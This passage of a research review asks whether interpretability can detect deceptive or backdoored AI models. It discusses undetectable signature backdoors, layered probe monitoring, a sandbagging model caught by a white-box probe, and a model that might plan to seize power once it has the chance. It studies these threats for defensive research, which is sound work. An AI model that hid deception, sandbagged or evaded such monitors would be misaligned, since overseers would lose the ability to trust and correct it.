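However, he wants only to refute the claim that interpretability will fail in nearly every possible future, so he needs only plausible stories, and he rates none of them as more than 50% likely. One story relies on *scale separation*, which lets engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel. If networks are similar, deception is a large-scale behaviour and only a few such behaviours are active at each token, so a monitor could check them with little computation. The story would fail for the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser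 and colleagues, where the hidden rule is low-level arithmetic that gives the same result on every ordinary input. This story therefore also depends on trained networks not being cryptographic.

### The comparison with verified software

Vaintrob supports this premise with a comparison to *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. No algorithm can do this for every program, but engineers still verify important ones. He cites verifiable versions of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This example overstates what engineers have done, because nobody has verified the whole Linux kernel. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, is a separate program with about 10,000 lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions. The developers of seL4 also designed it with the proof in mind.

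Trained networks differ from verified software in ways that weaken the comparison. A programmer usually knows why her code works. To verify it, she writes down her reasons, for instance as a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats, and a computer checks them. If part of the code is hard to verify, she can rewrite it. Nobody has a similar account of why a trained network works, gradient descent does not favour weights that are easy to prove things about, and an auditor cannot rewrite the model she is auditing. She may also lack a specification. A programmer can state exactly that one program must never read another's memory, but nobody can yet state exactly what it means for a model never to deceive its users.

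The comparison shows that even if no method works for every program, one may still work for the programs we care about. But it gives no evidence that trained networks are among the easy cases. If anything, it suggests that developers should build networks with auditing in mind.

Training is a closer parallel. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden threshold units can fit a given set of labelled examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) adds that this worst-case result does not make every practical case hard. Engineers do routinely train networks with billions of weights, but they can make the network larger until training becomes easy, and they can accept a few errors. An auditor must take the network as it is, and the one input in a trillion that she misses may be the trigger. If she only wants to know how the model treats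 typical inputs, she can accept a few errors too, and the parallel is more encouraging.

### Giving up on certainty

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he abandons this view for practical reasons. Existing tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no known right answer to check an explanation against. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy special cases. An auditor who finds no deception may have overlooked it, and nobody knows whether she would need to understand 90% or 99.99% of the model to rule it out.

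*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example of tool error. Cross-layer transcoders are a popular tool that replaces parts of a network with simpler units so that researchers can trace how the network reaches an output. On a toy model whose mechanism the researchers knew, the tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but misdescribed how the model produced it.

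Better tools could reduce these errors, whereas a true hardness result would apply to every efficient tool. Nanda therefore considers a breakthrough possible, especially if AI systems take over much of the research.

He agrees with the sceptics' conclusion about certification but doesn't rely on their premise. He does not expect anyone to establish with high confidence that a superintelligent model is free of deception, and he thinks black-box tests can't do it either. He is more optimistic about showing that a misaligned model is misaligned. This matches the asymmetry of coNP problems, where one counterexample settles the question but ruling them all out is hard.

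Nanda still supports using interpretability as one safeguard among several. A probe that takes little compute could monitor every output and trigger a slower check when it flags something. Researchers could also alter a model's activations to suppress its internal representation of being in a test. When a model behaves oddly, they could examine its internals for possible explanations, then test those by other means. Even a weak check helps if its errors differ from those of the other checks. If two checks each miss one deceptive model in ten and their errors are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. If they miss the same models, together they still miss one in ten.

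This layered defence works only if Vaintrob is right about trained networks. It would not help against an undetectable backdoor, because a combination of efficient detectors is itself an efficient detector, and the theorem applies to every efficient detector. The defender would need a layer that removes hidden behaviour without detecting it, as Goldwasser and colleagues' mitigators do.

A commenter with experience in neuroscience replied to Nanda that much the same obstacles hold back that field. The commenter thought many interpretability researchers seem to assume that neuroscience would be solved if scientists could observe and alter every neuron at will. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* examines a similar belief, that full access to a network offers a shortcut to understanding it. The theorems on circuit discovery support the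 commenter because they show that the search is hard even with complete access.

### Training networks that are easier to read

Some researchers train networks to be simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

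The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other component was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or similar small components, and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

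Another circuit, which the researchers draw in simplified form with 7 nodes and 4 connections, tracks whether the model is inside a nested list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that a long enough list would make the model close one bracket when it should close two. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict a failure that nobody had yet seen.

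However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues therefore think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Forcing more weights to zero in a model of a given size also makes its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes doing so as a challenge.

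Leo Gao, the first author, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method comes "at a terrible cost". He accepts the drawback of having to train a special model in order to get clean circuits. To learn about ordinary models, his team also trained *bridges*, which translate between the activations of sparse and ordinary models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

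Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's 2025 announcement of the work, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, so people may need automated tools to read them. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

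Sparse weights can make trained networks easier to interpret, but they do not remove worst-case hardness. In the vertex cover network described earlier, each hidden unit has only two inputs, and the smallest change query is still NP-hard.

### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small models trained on short stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary one, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But some of the circuits did not reflect what the full model was doing.

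In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about a boy with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, which requires "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. The search had apparently created a new behaviour by choosing which components to delete.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the sex of the person named first. The two people in the search examples were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also predict the pronoun by choosing the opposite of the second person's sex. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same sex, so it must have been using the person named first. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used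 the person named second and was almost always wrong when both had the same sex.

Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. One commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded components to switch off, so that a circuit can't depend on a lucky combination of deletions. Hadad and colleagues certify circuits in a similar way. However, this changes the task from finding a small circuit that works to finding one that works whatever the adversary switches off, and problems of that form are typical of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A more faithful circuit can therefore be harder to find. The commenter's adversary uses gradient ascent, adjusting its choices step by step to increase the circuit's error, which avoids some of the computation but may miss the worst combination.

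Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without first choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero, find the places in a text where this changes the model's predictions, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least three quarters of the effect of zeroing it, and restoring it only everywhere else must undo at most a quarter. The rule may apply to no more than half of the text.

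| Model | Share of weights forced to zero | Share of non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | About 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public model | None | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable rule. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects do have one. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, but an auditor would want to know what it does.

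*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. The model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active in each layer can fire at a time. A language model described what each of 100 neurons responds to, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would fire on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

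The ordinary model needed an eighth as many neurons per layer as the readable one, so readability has a drawback here too, though it may be a smaller one. Both models are tiny and trained on children's stories, and each circuit explains just one prediction.

Such a model can also provide the known right answer that Nanda says is missing. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer and compared what it found with the layer's real neurons. The average similarity was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer's whole computation, scored 0.71. Both tools were given the correct number of neurons, so they would probably do worse on a model where that number is unknown.

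### What the sceptics rely on

Vaintrob was answering *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, which mainly criticises *enumerative safety*, the plan to list all of a model's features and check each one for danger. Segerie argues that a single feature is neither safe nor dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only help a model recognise them, while dangerous abilities such as hacking come from many features working together. Because this objection is conceptual, a faster computer would not resolve it.

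Only one of Segerie's arguments is about computation. He says that because networks spread features over many neurons, an auditor would have to check every set of neurons, which is "totally computationally intractable". But as with the perceptron, a large number of possibilities doesn't prove that there is no faster method. Sparse autoencoders are trained to look for meaningful combinations of neurons without trying every set, though they make the errors just described. Adolfi and colleagues later proved a version of the intractability claim for exact circuit discovery, but Segerie's case does not depend on it.

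Segerie also points out that a model may have no plan to seize power until it gets the chance, so an auditor who looks earlier would not find one. This is like the unknown-trigger problem, except that the plan may not exist anywhere in the network until the model works it out.

Much of the rest of his case concerns the field's record up to 2023. Engineers rarely used interpretability tools in real products, and researchers mostly explained behaviours that ordinary testing had already revealed. He would rather monitor the reasoning that models write out in plain English and work on preventing deception. The audits in the previous section partly support him. The AI agent's best tools were black-box, but a white-box probe detected the sandbagging model that the human team had cleared.

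Two years later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) also argued from the field's track record. It attributed years of failure to a flawed foundational assumption and mentioned that Google DeepMind researchers had deprioritized sparse autoencoders. Such evidence is a good guide to what today's tools can do, but not to what is possible. Vaintrob nevertheless considers slow progress the most important criticism. He thinks human-level AI will very likely arrive before anyone has even crude white-box tools for tracking deception.

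Christopher Potts says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the stronger claim, that meaningful interpretability is impossible, usually comes from a belief that a model's quality and its interpretability inherently conflict. The weight-sparse models provide some evidence of this, because they need much more computation to reach the same ability. But larger sparse models improved in both quality and interpretability, so at the sizes tested so far the conflict looks more like a need for more computation than a fixed limit.

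Other sceptics compare large networks to ecosystems, whose future can't be predicted without watching it unfold. On this view, the quickest way to learn what a model will do is to run it. That may be true of its exact actions, but auditors usually ask broader questions, which can be easier to answer. For example, predicting a strong chess program's next move takes about as much work as running the program, but anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner.

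### What the authors of the theorems conclude

Researchers who proved the hardness theorems generally do not claim that trained networks are impossible to understand. Barceló and colleagues warn that their results concern worst cases, and Bassan and colleagues also build explainers for small networks. Christiano and colleagues' theorem against efficient defences came from ARC, which is betting that every network behaviour has an explanation.

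Adolfi and colleagues come closest to the strong reading because they doubt that trained networks are easy cases. They still recommend existing solvers for some of the hard queries.

Goldwasser and colleagues make the boldest claim, that detecting backdoors is impossible, but two years later some of the same researchers proposed ways to mitigate them. Ball and colleagues draw a sweeping conclusion about filters outside a model, which gives developers a reason to look inside it.
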